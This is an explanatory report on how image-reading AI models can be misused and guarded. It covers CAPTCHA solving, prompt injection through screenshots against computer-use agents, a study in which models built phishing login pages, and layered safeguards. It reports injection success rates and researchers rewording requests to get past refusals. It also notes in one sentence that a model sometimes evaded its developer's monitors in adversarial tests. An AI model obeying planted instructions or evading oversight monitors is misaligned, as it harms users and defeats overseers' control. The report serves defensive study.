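The model evidently failed on the same puzzles repeatedly. This helps websites that use the hard types, since an offender can't make up for a weak solver simply by letting it retry. It doesn't help websites whose puzzles the model usually solves on the first try.

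*CAPTURE* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 sub-types of puzzle from 31 vendors and also found the models less accurate than people. It adds that software around the models could raise their accuracy considerably. All these tests date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger models, so CAPTCHAs may now offer less protection.

The rules that come closest to covering CAPTCHAs are general. Google prohibits content that helps people get around protections against abuse. Anthropic forbids bypassing security controls without authorization and circumventing the guardrails or terms of other platforms. Under Anthropic's rule on other platforms, an agent that solves a CAPTCHA may be in breach if the website bans bots, even when the user means well.

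### Interpreting scientific images

Reading images adds least to the range of misuse when the same information already exists as text. For example, a user who has the name or formula for a molecule's structure can ask a text-only model about it. Image reading helps someone who has a diagram or a specimen but doesn't know what it shows. A correct answer might help that person make or find something dangerous, and a wrong one might hurt them.

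Outside experts who tested GPT-4V for OpenAI found that it could understand complex diagrams from scientific papers and sometimes assessed their claims critically. But it merged labels that were close together, overlooked mathematical symbols and stated errors with confidence. It misidentified fentanyl, carfentanil and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures, though it occasionally recognised poisonous mushrooms correctly. OpenAI concluded that nobody should rely on it to identify dangerous compounds or foods.

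Those mistakes made the model less useful to a would-be poisoner but more dangerous to someone picking mushrooms. Greater accuracy would reverse both effects, so the errors of 2023 are a poor reason to feel safe about later models. OpenAI also published the errors as examples rather than rates, so they give no baseline for measuring progress.

Medical images mostly lead to the second kind of harm. Doctors who tested GPT-4V found that it could read the same scan correctly once and wrongly the next time. Some errors came from the convention of displaying scans with the patient's left side on the right of the picture. A model that gets this backwards may place a tumour in the wrong lung. OpenAI said the model was unfit for any medical function. Anthropic still warns that Claude, though able to analyse general medical images, is not designed to interpret complex scans such as CTs and MRIs.

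Developers' rules on dangerous substances restrict the subject of a request, so they apply equally to a typed formula and a photographed one. Anthropic prohibits designing or making chemical and biological weapons, and blocks some responses automatically. Life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards through its verification programme. OpenAI bans weapons development, and Google lists instructions for making illegal substances as an example of prohibited content. Treating text and images alike fits OpenAI's view in 2023 that image input made no meaningful difference to weapons risks, though that view would need reassessing if a model could reliably interpret photographs of laboratory work.

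### Obeying words in a picture

In the cases so far, the user may be the offender, but in prompt injection the user is usually the victim. A third party places instructions in material that a model will read, hoping to divert the model from the user's task. The user gets a bad answer if the model can only write text, but may lose private data or money if it can click, type and pay.

Such instructions can also appear as text in an email or document. Reading images extends the problem to anything visible on a screen, and agents that operate computers often work from screenshots. The software takes a screenshot, the model chooses a click or keystroke, and the software carries it out and takes another screenshot.

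A screenshot doesn't record who wrote each piece of text in it. A picture of a shop's website may contain the shop's own buttons, an advertisement, a customer's review and a notice from the operating system. All of these reach the model as image tokens, in the same sequence as the tokens of the user's request. In 2025, OpenAI described how it trains models to rank the system's instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. This ranking relies on the software labelling each message with its source. The software can label a whole screenshot as untrusted, but that label applies equally to the shop's "Continue" button and the customer's review.

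An agent can't do its job if it ignores every instruction on the screen. A booking form may tell visitors to enter dates with the day before the month, and an agent that disregards this will book the wrong date. The user wants the agent to follow that instruction despite never having typed it. So the agent has to decide whether following a piece of text would serve the user's task, and an attacker can write text that appears to serve it. Filtering out words that look like commands doesn't solve this, because ordinary web pages are full of commands.

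OpenAI reports large gains against prompt injection in general. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, distinguishes direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, from indirect ones, in which the instructions arrive in third-party content. Resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23 per cent to 99.79 per cent, so failures fell eighteenfold, from 377 in every 10,000 attacks to 21. The 96.23 per cent figure matches the 3.77 per cent failure rate that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (August 2026) reported for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

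The attacks in that test came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built to find weaknesses in its other models. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's approach in training, and wrote that training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's injections made it highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. When a model has trained on attacks from the same source as the test, a high score is weaker evidence that it would resist attacks from other sources.

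A test with the outside company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, call software tools or operate computers. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 per cent for Astra, with safeguards switched on, and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This roughly threefold improvement is substantial but much smaller than the eighteenfold drop in OpenAI's own test, although the two tests count failures differently, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable. The Gray Swan result is probably the better guide to what a persistent outsider could achieve.

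Neither result is specific to images. OpenAI's internal figure covers indirect attacks as a whole, and the Gray Swan figure combines computer use with coding and other tools. A model could resist injected text very well and words in a screenshot less well, and readers couldn't tell from either figure.

Figures for attacks through images are less encouraging, though they come from other systems. *VPI-Bench* (2025) contains 306 cases on five platforms in which a web page displays malicious instructions. In the worst results among the systems tested, attacks succeeded in 51 per cent of cases against agents that control a computer and 100 per cent against agents that control only a browser. Existing defences helped little, though the agents date from mid-2025. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reported that attacks through images had real effects in 20.3 per cent of 600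 cases on open agents.

Working through a graphical screen may also make an agent easier to attack. A superalign web page reproduces figures from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks on an agent confined to coding with text-based tools had a success rate of zero after 200 attempts. Against an agent using a graphical interface, the rate was 78.6 per cent without extra safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. This is a secondary source about a model that Anthropic has since replaced. The coding agent also had a more constrained job, so the images may not explain the whole gap. But a gap this large is a reason for developers to publish results for screenshots separately.

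Usage policies offer little protection here. Anthropic forbids its customers to use prompt injection, but the person who plants text on a website may never have been a customer. Developers therefore restrict the agent. Under its confirmation policy, OpenAI instructs Astra to get the user's approval before some consequential actions, such as making a purchase or sending certain messages.

OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Unauthorized transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent, and those by Astra from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent. Astra leaked data about as often with the policy (4.5 per cent) as without it (4.3 per cent). The simulations tested an agent's judgement in confusing situations rather than its resistance to planted instructions, so they don't show how often the pause would stop an injection. The pause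 can stop one only if the agent recognises that the action needs approval and the user reads the request before agreeing.

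## Building fraudulent websites from screenshots and descriptions

A model that turns pictures into code lowers the barrier to fraud only if it gives people who can't program a working fake page more cheaply or easily than a phishing kit does. Since mid-2025, security companies have published many reports of criminals building fake sites with AI. Hardly any show that a criminal gave the AI a picture, so the best evidence on what a screenshot adds comes from an experiment.

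### The PhishGen experiment

*PHISHGEN* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by asking them to imitate the login pages of Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and the American bank Wells Fargo. Every request contained text, and some also included either a screenshot of the real page or its HTML. Ten of the models can read images. The other four read only text and are "uncensored", meaning they are open-weight models modified to rarely refuse.

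The models answered 96.8 per cent of 30,192 requests. Ji and colleagues had varied the wording to get past refusals, so a plain request might succeed less often. Of the answers, 96.2 per cent displayed as a proper web page. The researchers then typed invented login details into each page and checked whether its code captured and stored them. Only 38.7 per cent of the displayed pages passed. Multiplying the three rates gives the share of all requests that ended in a working phishing page:

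$$0.968\times 0.962\times 0.387\approx 0.36$$

A phishing page needs little working logic, but most of these pages lacked even that.

Ji and colleagues recruited 61 people online, showed them each imitation beside the original, and asked them to rate the similarity from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("nearly identical"). The average was 2.02, and the raters agreed with one another only moderately. The comparison was stricter than the one most victims make, because few people have the real page open next to the fake. The score also measures only resemblance, so a page that scores 2 might still fool someone in a hurry.

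The averages combine models with very different results. Of the pages that displayed, 89.7 per cent of those built by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 worked, compared with 79.1 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 and 70.9 per cent for a small version of Google's Gemini 2.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini scored about 3 for likeness. The uncensored models rarely exceeded 45.4 per cent on function and averaged 1.66 for likeness. Ji and colleagues conclude that a model's ability matters as well as its willingness, and that removing refusals doesn't make a weak model good at building websites.

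That conclusion holds for small models. All four uncensored ones had seven or eight billion parameters, and the experiment included no large model with its refusals removed. This gap matters because Meta lets anyone download Llama 4, one of the three strongest models in the test. Ji and colleagues class it as commercial because they used it through an online service, but an offender with enough computing power could run it without any provider watching.

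GPT-5.1, the newest model, did much worse than its predecessor, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. It answered 81 per cent of the requests, and 34 per cent of its pages worked. It usually produced a generic login page that didn't mention the brand. GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be worse at programming than GPT-4.1, so its safety training probably explains most of the difference. A model can apparently give much less harmful help without refusing outright.

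### What a screenshot changed

Adding a screenshot to a basic text request raised the average likeness from 1.86 to 2.54. Adding a written description of the page's appearance instead raised it only to 1.93. The screenshot also raised the share of pages with a recognisable logo from 13.6 to 30.6 per cent.

These comparisons overstate the benefit of screenshots, because the text-only results include the four uncensored models and the screenshot results can't include them. Those models received 44 per cent of the text-only requests and produced some of the poorest copies, which made the text-only results worse.

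Ji and colleagues don't publish separate text-only results for the ten image-reading models. The middle column below narrows down those results using their totals for each model and each type of request. It gives ranges because the totals don't show exactly how some results divide between the two groups of models. All three columns leave out the requests that included HTML.

| | Text only, all 14 models | Text only, ten image-reading models (calculated) | Text and screenshot, same ten models |
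|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the model didn't answer | 1.2% | about 2% | 4.9% |
| Pages with a recognisable logo | 15.1% | 19–23% | 30.2% |
| Pages that a logo-based detector caught | 11.4% | 17–20% | 28.2% |

The published figures suggest that providing a screenshot doubled the share of pages with a logo. Comparing the same models with and without a screenshot gives a smaller increase, between a third and three fifths. The gain in likeness would probably shrink too, but the likeness ratings cover too few pages to repeat the calculation.

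The models declined more than twice as often when given a screenshot, though they still answered about 95 per cent of the requests. The better copies that screenshots produced were also easier to catch, at least for Phishpedia, the detector tested, which recognises brands by their logos.

Ji and colleagues don't say how many of the pages made from screenshots worked. A screenshot doesn't show what happens to the details someone types in, so there is little reason to expect a large gain in working pages. If so, pictures help with a page's appearance, which the models already handled passably, but not with the harder job of making it work.

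Ji and colleagues deliberately left out lesser-known brands, because a poor copy might only mean that the original was missing from the model's training data. This choice may understate how much a screenshot helps. The training data probably includes many descriptions of Facebook's login page and code for it, so a model can imitate the page partly from memory. The data is less likely to include the login page of a small regional bank, so a screenshot should help more there.

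### Models against kits

Ji and colleagues compared the models' pages with 64 phishing kits that imitate the same four brands, taken from a collection of 4,409 that other researchers had gathered between 2021 and 2025. Of the kits, 57.8 per cent worked, compared with 38.7 per cent of the models' pages. The kits also had recognisable logos more often (42.2 per cent compared with 18.2 per cent), because they usually include a copy of the real logo file. Kits and models reproduced the brand's name about equally well. Ji and colleagues give no likeness scores for the kits.

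The three strongest models beat the kits' 57.8 per cent success rate, but that rate is probably too low. Thirteen kits were impossible to test because their makers had left the address that receives the stolen details blank for the buyer to fill in. Of the other 51 kits, 37 worked, or 72.5 per cent. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 still beat that rate and Gemini falls slightly below it, though small differences mean little with so few kits.

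An offender needs only one page that works, so comparing averages may be misleading. Someone with a working kit can reuse it. Earlier research that Ji and colleagues cite found that kits sharing the same landing-page script appeared on about 47 domains on average. Someone with a model can discard a bad page and ask for another, at a cost of between 0.2 and 71 US cents with the commercial models tested. A model's clearest advantage is that it can attempt to imitate any brand, whereas a kit covers only the brands its maker chose.

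Since the experiment, developers have released models that write better code, some with stricter safeguards, so the figures are a poor guide to current models and could be too low or too high. They also cover only one step of a fraud. Ji and colleagues left out hosting the page, registering a domain, getting victims to visit and avoiding takedown. They didn't edit the code by hand, but they had the models redo 9,383 pages that had come out badly, so the results apply to a user willing to retry.

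### What criminals have used

The first well-documented case involved v0, an AI site builder from Vercel. De la Hoz (2025), in *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites*, reported that criminals had used it to copy the sign-in pages of several brands, including a customer of Okta, which manages logins for businesses. An Okta vice president told Axios that the company had never before seen criminals build the phishing site itself with generative AI (*Hackers abuse generative AI tool to create phishing sites in 30 seconds*, 2025). De la Hoz says the criminals used "simple text prompts", and the report doesn't show anyone using a picture. Ten months later, DeHarty (2026), in *Steal Smarter, Not Harder*, found criminals still making phishing pages with Vercel's tool, again from text.

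Making a close copy of a website may not require a screenshot, because the AI website builder v0 can recreate a public page from its web address. Malwarebytes' *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (2026) describes an imitation of the security company's own site, with a label in the code that pointed to v0. Malwarebytes doesn't establish whether the site's operator used a web address, a screenshot or a description.

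Some phishing pages are so plain that a screenshot would hardly have helped to build them. In June 2026, the security company Kaspersky reported more than 8,000 phishing emails in 30 days that relied on Tencent's EdgeOne Pages, a platform for building and hosting web applications with AI. The emails led to a page with almost nothing on it except a form for a name, email address and password (Davison, 2026, *Corporate phishing technique uses popular AI web development platform*). Kaspersky's account contains no sign of image input.

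A more polished page that turned up in September imitated the antivirus company Avast and told visitors in Belgium that their subscription had renewed for €129.99. *Scammers leave AI fingerprints all over fake antivirus renewal page* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Malwarebytes found polite notes in the code explaining that the form didn't yet send data anywhere. The notes read like an AI assistant's summary of unfinished work, but Malwarebytes said the files alone couldn't prove that AI had written the page. The files also don't show that anyone supplied a screenshot. If a model did write the page, it had the same fault as most of those in PhishGen, which looked finished but did nothing.

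The closest thing to a real case of image input comes from the security company Gen Digital. In *VibeScams*, Rubín, Kramár and Zíka (2025) note that some site builders can recreate a site from a screenshot. They write that the attacker behind a fake German technical-support page "likely just uploaded a screenshot" of an older scam page. This is a guess based on how the page looked, and criminals already had a version of the page in the older scam.

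BlueKit, a subscription phishing service, advertises AI but supplies its fake pages as ready-made templates. It offered more than 40 when the security company Varonis got access to it, according to *Meet Bluekit* (2026). Its AI assistant produced a phishing campaign outline that was full of placeholders. By September the template library had grown to 97 brands in 176 variants, according to Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026). Neither report shows BlueKit using a model to read images.

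AI also figures in phishing in other ways, which reports don't always distinguish. *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious* (Maundrill, 2026) covers a service whose AI feature writes the lures, the messages that draw victims in. *AI brands as bait* (2026), by Microsoft's threat researchers, describes criminals who use the names of AI products to attract victims. In one case, a ChatGPT-themed lure led to a phishing kit for collecting credit card data. These reports are evidence that AI has become useful to phishers, but not that phishers are using models to build the fraudulent pages.

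Several companies have tried to count AI-built scam sites:

| Source of the count | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Digital | Malicious AI-generated sites it blocked, January to August 2025 | About 140,000 |
| Proofpoint | Links to sites on the builder Lovable that it detected as threats, from February 2025 | Tens of thousands a month |
| Netcraft | Domains made with illicit AI tools | Nearly 100,000 |

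Thales' *Cyber attackers are using AI tools to build realistic fake websites* gives the Netcraft count, along with an estimate that such sites make up 6 to 7 per cent of all phishing. Gen Digital's examples include addresses at Squarespace and Webflow, where customers can also build pages by hand, so its count may include sites made without AI. Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* describes campaigns in which the AI-built page only redirected victims to an existing phishing kit. None of the three counts lists sites made from pictures separately.

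The security companies are more impressed by AI-built pages than PhishGen's raters were. Rubín and colleagues tried free versions of several builders and found the results "fairly convincing", though they had made only the designs, not the working parts. Proofpoint's researchers got fully functional phishing sites from Lovable in one or two requests. Site builders combine a model with software that assembles and hosts the site. PhishGen's models lacked that software, which may explain much of the gap in function. The companies also pick striking examples, and they sell protection against the threat they describe. PhishGen's averages include every poor page from every weak model, and a criminal would throw most of those pages away.

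### Copies that need no vision model

Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2026) provides some of the best evidence for the view that image-reading models add little to existing tools. It describes LogoKit, a phishing kit that shows each victim a fake login form over a current screenshot of their employer's website. The kit identifies the employer, then gets the company's logo and the screenshot from ordinary commercial web services. Barracuda's account doesn't mention an image-reading model, and the kit doesn't need one, because the screenshot looks more like the real page than a model's version in code could.

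Parts of this method are older than multimodal chatbots. Mascellino (2026) notes in *LogoKit Phishing Kit Screenshots Victim Sites in Real Time* that LogoKit was already fetching logos in 2021. On 21 February 2023, three weeks before OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4, Mertens (2023) described in *Phishing Page Branded with Your Corporate Website* a fake login page with a screenshot of the victim's company site in the background.

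Krebs on Security (2026) describes another criminal service, Starkiller, which relays the real login page to the victim instead of copying it, and records what they type. In device-code phishing, the victim usually enters a code on the service's genuine website. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress saw 1,380 per cent more of these attacks in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. Huntress links much of the increase to subscription services that include AI-powered workflows. AI may therefore be contributing to the growth of a kind of phishing that needs no fake page.

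Criminals can already buy kits that produce perfect copies of large companies' login pages, so a model that reads screenshots may add little there. It could matter more where nobody sells a kit, for example to a beginner who wants to imitate a small shop. McCarty Carino (2026), in *AI makes it easier to code websites, including ones that scam consumers*, came across a probable AI-built scam site while searching for Davines, an Italian hair-care brand. A criminal selling kits has less reason to make one for a brand like that than for Facebook. But an offender can also have AI build such a site from a text description or a web address, so even here much of the added risk comes from AI site builders in general, whether or not they can read images.

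### How site builders and defenders respond

Companies that run AI site builders often host the finished sites too, which gives them information that a model lacks. If a page imitates a bank's login form, the host can check whether the page's address is connected with the bank, where the form sends its data, and what else the account has published.

According to Proofpoint, Lovable took down a group of hundreds of phishing domains within a week of Proofpoint's report. In July 2025, Lovable introduced automatic checks on user requests and daily scans of published projects, and it planned further checks on accounts. Proofpoint had met no such obstacles when it built its test sites earlier that year. This account of the new checks comes from Lovable, which gave no figures on how many malicious sites they stop or how many honest users they block.

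Vercel restricted access to the phishing sites Okta found and worked with Okta on ways to report others. Rubín and colleagues contacted 12 builders about the malicious sites they found and praised several, including Lovable and Webflow, for banning sites quickly. However, a ban comes only after a site is online, when some visitors may already have handed over their details.

Malwarebytes is more critical, saying that site builders let customers copy well-known brands without verification, that some don't even confirm an email address, and that most fixes come after the damage. DeHarty's report of continued abuse at Vercel supports the complaint, though it doesn't show how much abuse Vercel's measures prevented. What any builder can do is also limited. De la Hoz found public copies of v0's software, which people can run without Vercel's rules, much as they can run an open-weight model.

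Phishing detectors have to adapt as well. Phishpedia caught 53.1 per cent of the kits in PhishGen but only 15.5 per cent of the models' pages, largely because it relies on logos. Ji and colleagues recommend combining several signals, such as a brand's name next to a sign-in form and styling patterns that the models share. Within each model's output, 73 per cent of pages belonged to the largest group of near-identical designs. Newer models may style pages differently, so detectors would need regular retraining. LogoKit is another difficulty because it assembles a new page for each victim, leaving no fixed template to match.

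Okta and Barracuda both recommend passkeys, which don't rely on users recognising a fake site. A passkey signs a user in with a cryptographic key tied to the real site's domain, so it doesn't work on any other domain, however good the copy. De la Hoz calls tying sign-in to the real site "the only reliable defence", and argues that organisations can no longer rely on teaching people to spot imperfect copies. Okta sells a product of this kind, but Barracuda gives the same advice about fake pages made without AI.

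Passkeys protect little besides logins, and they don't help someone who approves an attacker's sign-in on the genuine website, as in device-code phishing. They also don't protect a card number typed into a fake shop, or the name and phone number that the false Avast page requested. Against those frauds, people still depend on security software that blocks the site, the host taking it down, and their own checks before paying. Malwarebytes advises shoppers to back out if the payment summary doesn't show the merchant's name, which the imitation of Malwarebytes' own site hid.

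## The safeguards developers apply to image inputs

Browsers, web hosts and passkeys can stop a fraudulent page only after someone has built it, but the developer of the model that builds the page can act earlier. If a user uploads a screenshot of a bank's sign-in page and types "Build this page for me", the service can check the image, screen any text in it, let the model answer or refuse, screen the answer, and monitor the account for signs of abuse. Each of these safeguards uses a different part of the available information.

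GPT-4V is the first documented case, and its 2023 safety report covers most of these layers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published much about the filters around their newer models, but less about how those filters handle images.

### The picture and the words in it

One safeguard checks the uploaded image itself. For GPT-4V, OpenAI detected explicit images the same way it did for DALL·E, its image generator. This kind of detector can flag an explicit photograph whatever the user types beside it, but it can't detect what the user wants done with the image. A bank's sign-in page would pass, because it is public and contains nothing explicit.

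The service can then look for text in the image. GPT-4V's service used optical character recognition (OCR), which converts writing in an image into ordinary text, and calculated moderation scores for the result. It also checked the user's typed words. The aim was to stop requests from getting past the text filters just because they arrived as images.

Optical character recognition (OCR) lets a developer reuse its text filters on images, but it extracts only the words. Given an image of a bank's login page, the filter would receive the bank's name, "Username", "Password" and perhaps a fraud warning. Those words are harmless without the logo and layout, which the filter would not receive. If a drawing contained no writing, the filter would have nothing to score.

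OpenAI tested GPT-4V on screenshots of text requests that the model was supposed to refuse. The model's safety training and the refusal system around it together met the company's internal target of refusing 100 per cent of them. OCR is well suited to these screenshots because the words in the picture make up the entire request. The result is good evidence that OpenAI had fixed a weakness it knew about, but it reveals little about how the safeguards handle pictures whose meaning lies outside their words.

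### The model's own refusal

A request that passes these checks reaches the model, which can connect the sign-in page with the instruction to build it. Whether it then refuses depends largely on its training.

GPT-4V already refused disallowed text as reliably as its underlying language model, so OpenAI aimed the new training at requests that combine text and pictures, especially those in which each part is harmless on its own. To make examples of illicit requests, OpenAI used GPT-4 to help convert text from its existing refusal data into requests in which pictures carried part of the meaning. Human reviewers removed poor conversions. OpenAI also varied the system messages, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to make the refusals more robust.

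The training also covered requests for ungrounded inferences about people. Those examples came from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad answers, and they too went through human review.

After this training, the model refused 97.2 per cent of requests for illicit advice and every request for an ungrounded inference. The 100 per cent figure for screenshots comes from testing the model together with the refusal system on different requests, so the gap between 97.2 and 100 per cent doesn't measure what the refusal system added.

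OpenAI made each example of an illicit request from text that a model should refuse, so the training covered combinations that have a harmful typed version, unlike the rooftop case. The refusal rate also doesn't show this limit. Training on the converted requests might still help with cases like the rooftop one, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

A model must also recognise what an image means before it can refuse a request because of that meaning. Testers found that GPT-4V recognised the historical meaning of the Templar cross but missed its adoption by hate groups in the United States. OpenAI added refusals for some, but not all, obviously hateful requests.

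OpenAI also graded the style of refusals and counted only short ones as correct. The share with the right style rose from 44.4 to 72.2 per cent for illicit advice and from 7.5 to 50 per cent for ungrounded inferences, but the model was still less reliable at keeping refusals short than at refusing.

### The answer and the account

An output filter checks what the model has written. The output is text or code even when the request was a picture, so the filter doesn't have to interpret images. If the picture hid the harmful part of a request from earlier checks, the answer may still state it explicitly. A request for a bank's login page is harder to judge, because a phisher and a designer at the bank would both want HTML with the bank's name and a password field.

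For GPT-4V, OpenAI used its existing classifiers, which sort content into categories, on text inputs and outputs. It says they inform "post-hoc enforcement", or action after the event. That may lead to measures against an account, but the user may already have the answer by then.

Developers who monitor accounts may see nothing wrong with one request to copy a sign-in page, but a user who requests copies of thirty banks' pages in an evening warrants a closer look. Monitoring can't prevent the first copy, and developers usually can't track the code once the user has saved it elsewhere.

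Records of use can also help developers improve the other layers. Before GPT-4V's full release, OpenAI gave more than a thousand people early access and studied samples of their requests from July and August 2023. A fifth of the sampled requests were for a general explanation or description of an image. Among these, OpenAI found questions about diagnoses, medication and private information, which it used to refine its tests and safeguards.

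### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra

The safeguards around GPT-6 Astra include activation classifiers, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6. These examine the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a request, rather than only the input and output text.

Activation classifiers could suit images well because the model's internal numbers can reflect the picture and the typed words together. A classifier might therefore detect a harmful combination that neither the picture nor the words would reveal alone. However, OpenAI added these classifiers to detect cyber abuse, and its account of Astra's safeguards doesn't discuss pictures, so this advantage is unconfirmed.

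The stricter limits for higher-risk accounts work partly through the model itself. According to the system card, OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can adjust which requests the model refuses. For these accounts, Astra refuses a wider range of potentially dangerous cyber requests, and the monitoring covers more context. An account's history can therefore affect how Astra answers the next request, as well as whether OpenAI closes the account. OpenAI's description of the safeguards doesn't explain how the company assesses an account's risk, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well OpenAI identifies higher-risk accounts.

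When Astra uses tools, a separate monitor checks its reasoning and actions for unauthorized behaviour and can stop the task. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then have to review the action before it continues, while a task running through the programming interface (API) stops. The monitor mainly guards against the model exceeding its instructions, rather than against users giving it harmful instructions. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors in adversarial tests that pushed it to escape detection.

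The OpenAI system card includes tests that use disallowed requests combining pictures and text, and measure how often the response is safe. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and a decline on hateful content wasn't statistically significant. These results can't be compared with GPT-4V's 97.2 per cent refusal rate from 2023, because OpenAI now counts safe completions, which include harmless help as well as refusals.

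OpenAI runs its main safety benchmarks without the safeguards outside the model, to check how the model itself behaves. This makes the model's weaknesses easier to find but doesn't measure how much the outer safeguards help. OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when someone asks it, as an agent, to help commit fraud. This result is general, but it is the most relevant one for the bank's sign-in page.

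### What happens when a Claude classifier fires

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put more of its protection outside the model, in new classifiers. It describes these as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse, including jailbreak attempts, and prevent Fable from responding. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 also lists work that would speed up frontier AI development. The new classifiers supplement older ones that block harmful chemical and biological requests.

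According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 run on every request and review everything the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memories and material from connected services. Words the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

An uploaded picture presumably counts as something the model reads, but Anthropic doesn't mention images in its explanation or specify whether a classifier examines the picture itself or only text taken from it. A classifier limited to text would miss whatever OCR misses.

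When a classifier flags a request, the service usually runs it again on a less capable Claude model. Requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8, while those about biology, chemistry or frontier AI development go to Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer identifies the model that wrote it. The rest of the conversation stays on that Opus model unless the user switches back to Fable. Switching back may trigger the classifier again if the original request is still in the conversation.

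If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model. API customers have to set up switching themselves; until they do, their software receives only a notice that the model has stopped. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning and does not pass them to Opus. Opus has its own safeguards and may also block requests it receives. A classifier can also cut off an answer that Fable has already begun.

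This arrangement applies the idea of marginal risk. Anthropic designed the classifiers to keep users from reaching Fable's most advanced abilities in dangerous areas, while still allowing the help that an Opus model would give. The extra risk is small only if Opus adds little to what offenders can already do. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far better for honest users than a refusal. At launch, more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions involved no switch to Opus.

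Each classifier also needs a boundary between what it allows and what it blocks. Anthropic's biology classifier blocks harmful and dual-use requests, plus a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless. A wider margin reduces the chance of missing a dangerous request but causes more false alarms. Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber classifiers for Fable 5.1 cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though the company kept a wide margin because the new model was more capable.

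None of the published categories mentions fraudulent websites. The cyber category includes "attack tooling", which might cover some phishing pages, but a request to copy a sign-in page looks much like ordinary web design. The announcement that introduced the classifiers also promoted Fable 5's ability to rebuild a web application's code from screenshots alone. The main safeguards against the bank request may therefore be the model's own refusal and later detection.

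Models' refusals leave gaps that other safeguards need to cover. Anthropic (2026) gave several models control of a computer in a closed test environment and asked them to carry out 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, Mythos 5.1 refused 87.5 per cent of the tasks, Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6 per cent, and Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each refused 79.5 per cent. These figures don't separate the effect of images from that of written instructions.

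Standing instructions can help too. The Fable 5.1 system card also covers Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model with looser safeguards. In single-message tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions on claude.ai, Anthropic's website, improved its answers. Businesses that build on the API write their own instructions, so their users may get different behaviour from the same model.

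Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days. It uses the records to find attacks spread over many requests and to reduce false alarms, and says it won't use them to train models. It also gives vetted security and biology organisations access to Mythos, with some safeguards loosened.

OpenAI and Anthropic both make some of their protection depend on who is asking. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a model lacks the context to recognise misuse, since the service can supply some of that context. In principle, an identity check could distinguish a bank's designer from a stranger. But the programmes the two companies describe are for advanced security work and biology, so a request to copy a web page would get no such check.

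The table separates the measures that OpenAI and Anthropic tie to images from those they describe only in general:

| Layer | Described for images | Described only in general |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | GPT-4V: detection of explicit pictures | Fable models: classifiers review files |
| Words in the picture | GPT-4V: OCR and moderation scores | – |
| Refusal by the model | GPT-4V: training on mixed requests; GPT-6 Astra: tests on mixed requests | GPT-6 Astra: stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts |
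| Answer | – | GPT-4V: classifiers on text outputs; Fable models: classifiers that can stop an answer midway |
| Account | GPT-4V: study of early users' requests | GPT-6 Astra: monitoring across conversations; Fable models: 30-day records |

General safeguards may well work on image inputs. An output filter, for example, needs no special design for them. But without published tests on images, outsiders can't tell how well these safeguards work on them.

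### Guard models that judge picture and text together

A guard model is a separate model that checks whether an input or output is harmful. One that accepts images can assess a picture and a request together. Researchers published two systems for this purpose in August 2026. SafeAtlas Guard was trained on a very large set of graded examples, while COMIC, the filter mentioned earlier that checks an action together with its target, uses fixed rules.

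In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained SafeAtlas Guard to assess a picture alone, a picture with a request, or a picture with both a request and an answer, so a service could use it at several layers. It rates risk on five levels, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe, with three disputed or uncertain levels in between.

The training set contains about 1.5 million examples based on 746,895 pictures from the web and image generators. Other models wrote requests and answers to go with the pictures. Three existing guard models then judged each request and answer. One has three possible verdicts and the others have two each, which gives $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ combinations. Wang and colleagues sorted these into the five levels and reserved the two extreme levels for unanimous verdicts.

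This method may understate the danger of some combinations. Qwen3Guard, the judge with three verdicts, reads only text, so it is unlikely to flag harmless words paired with a picture that makes them dangerous. An example can't reach the clearly unsafe level unless Qwen3Guard flags it. Still, most labels seem sound. Human reviewers checked 4,500 examples and found 94.3 per cent of the labels correct.

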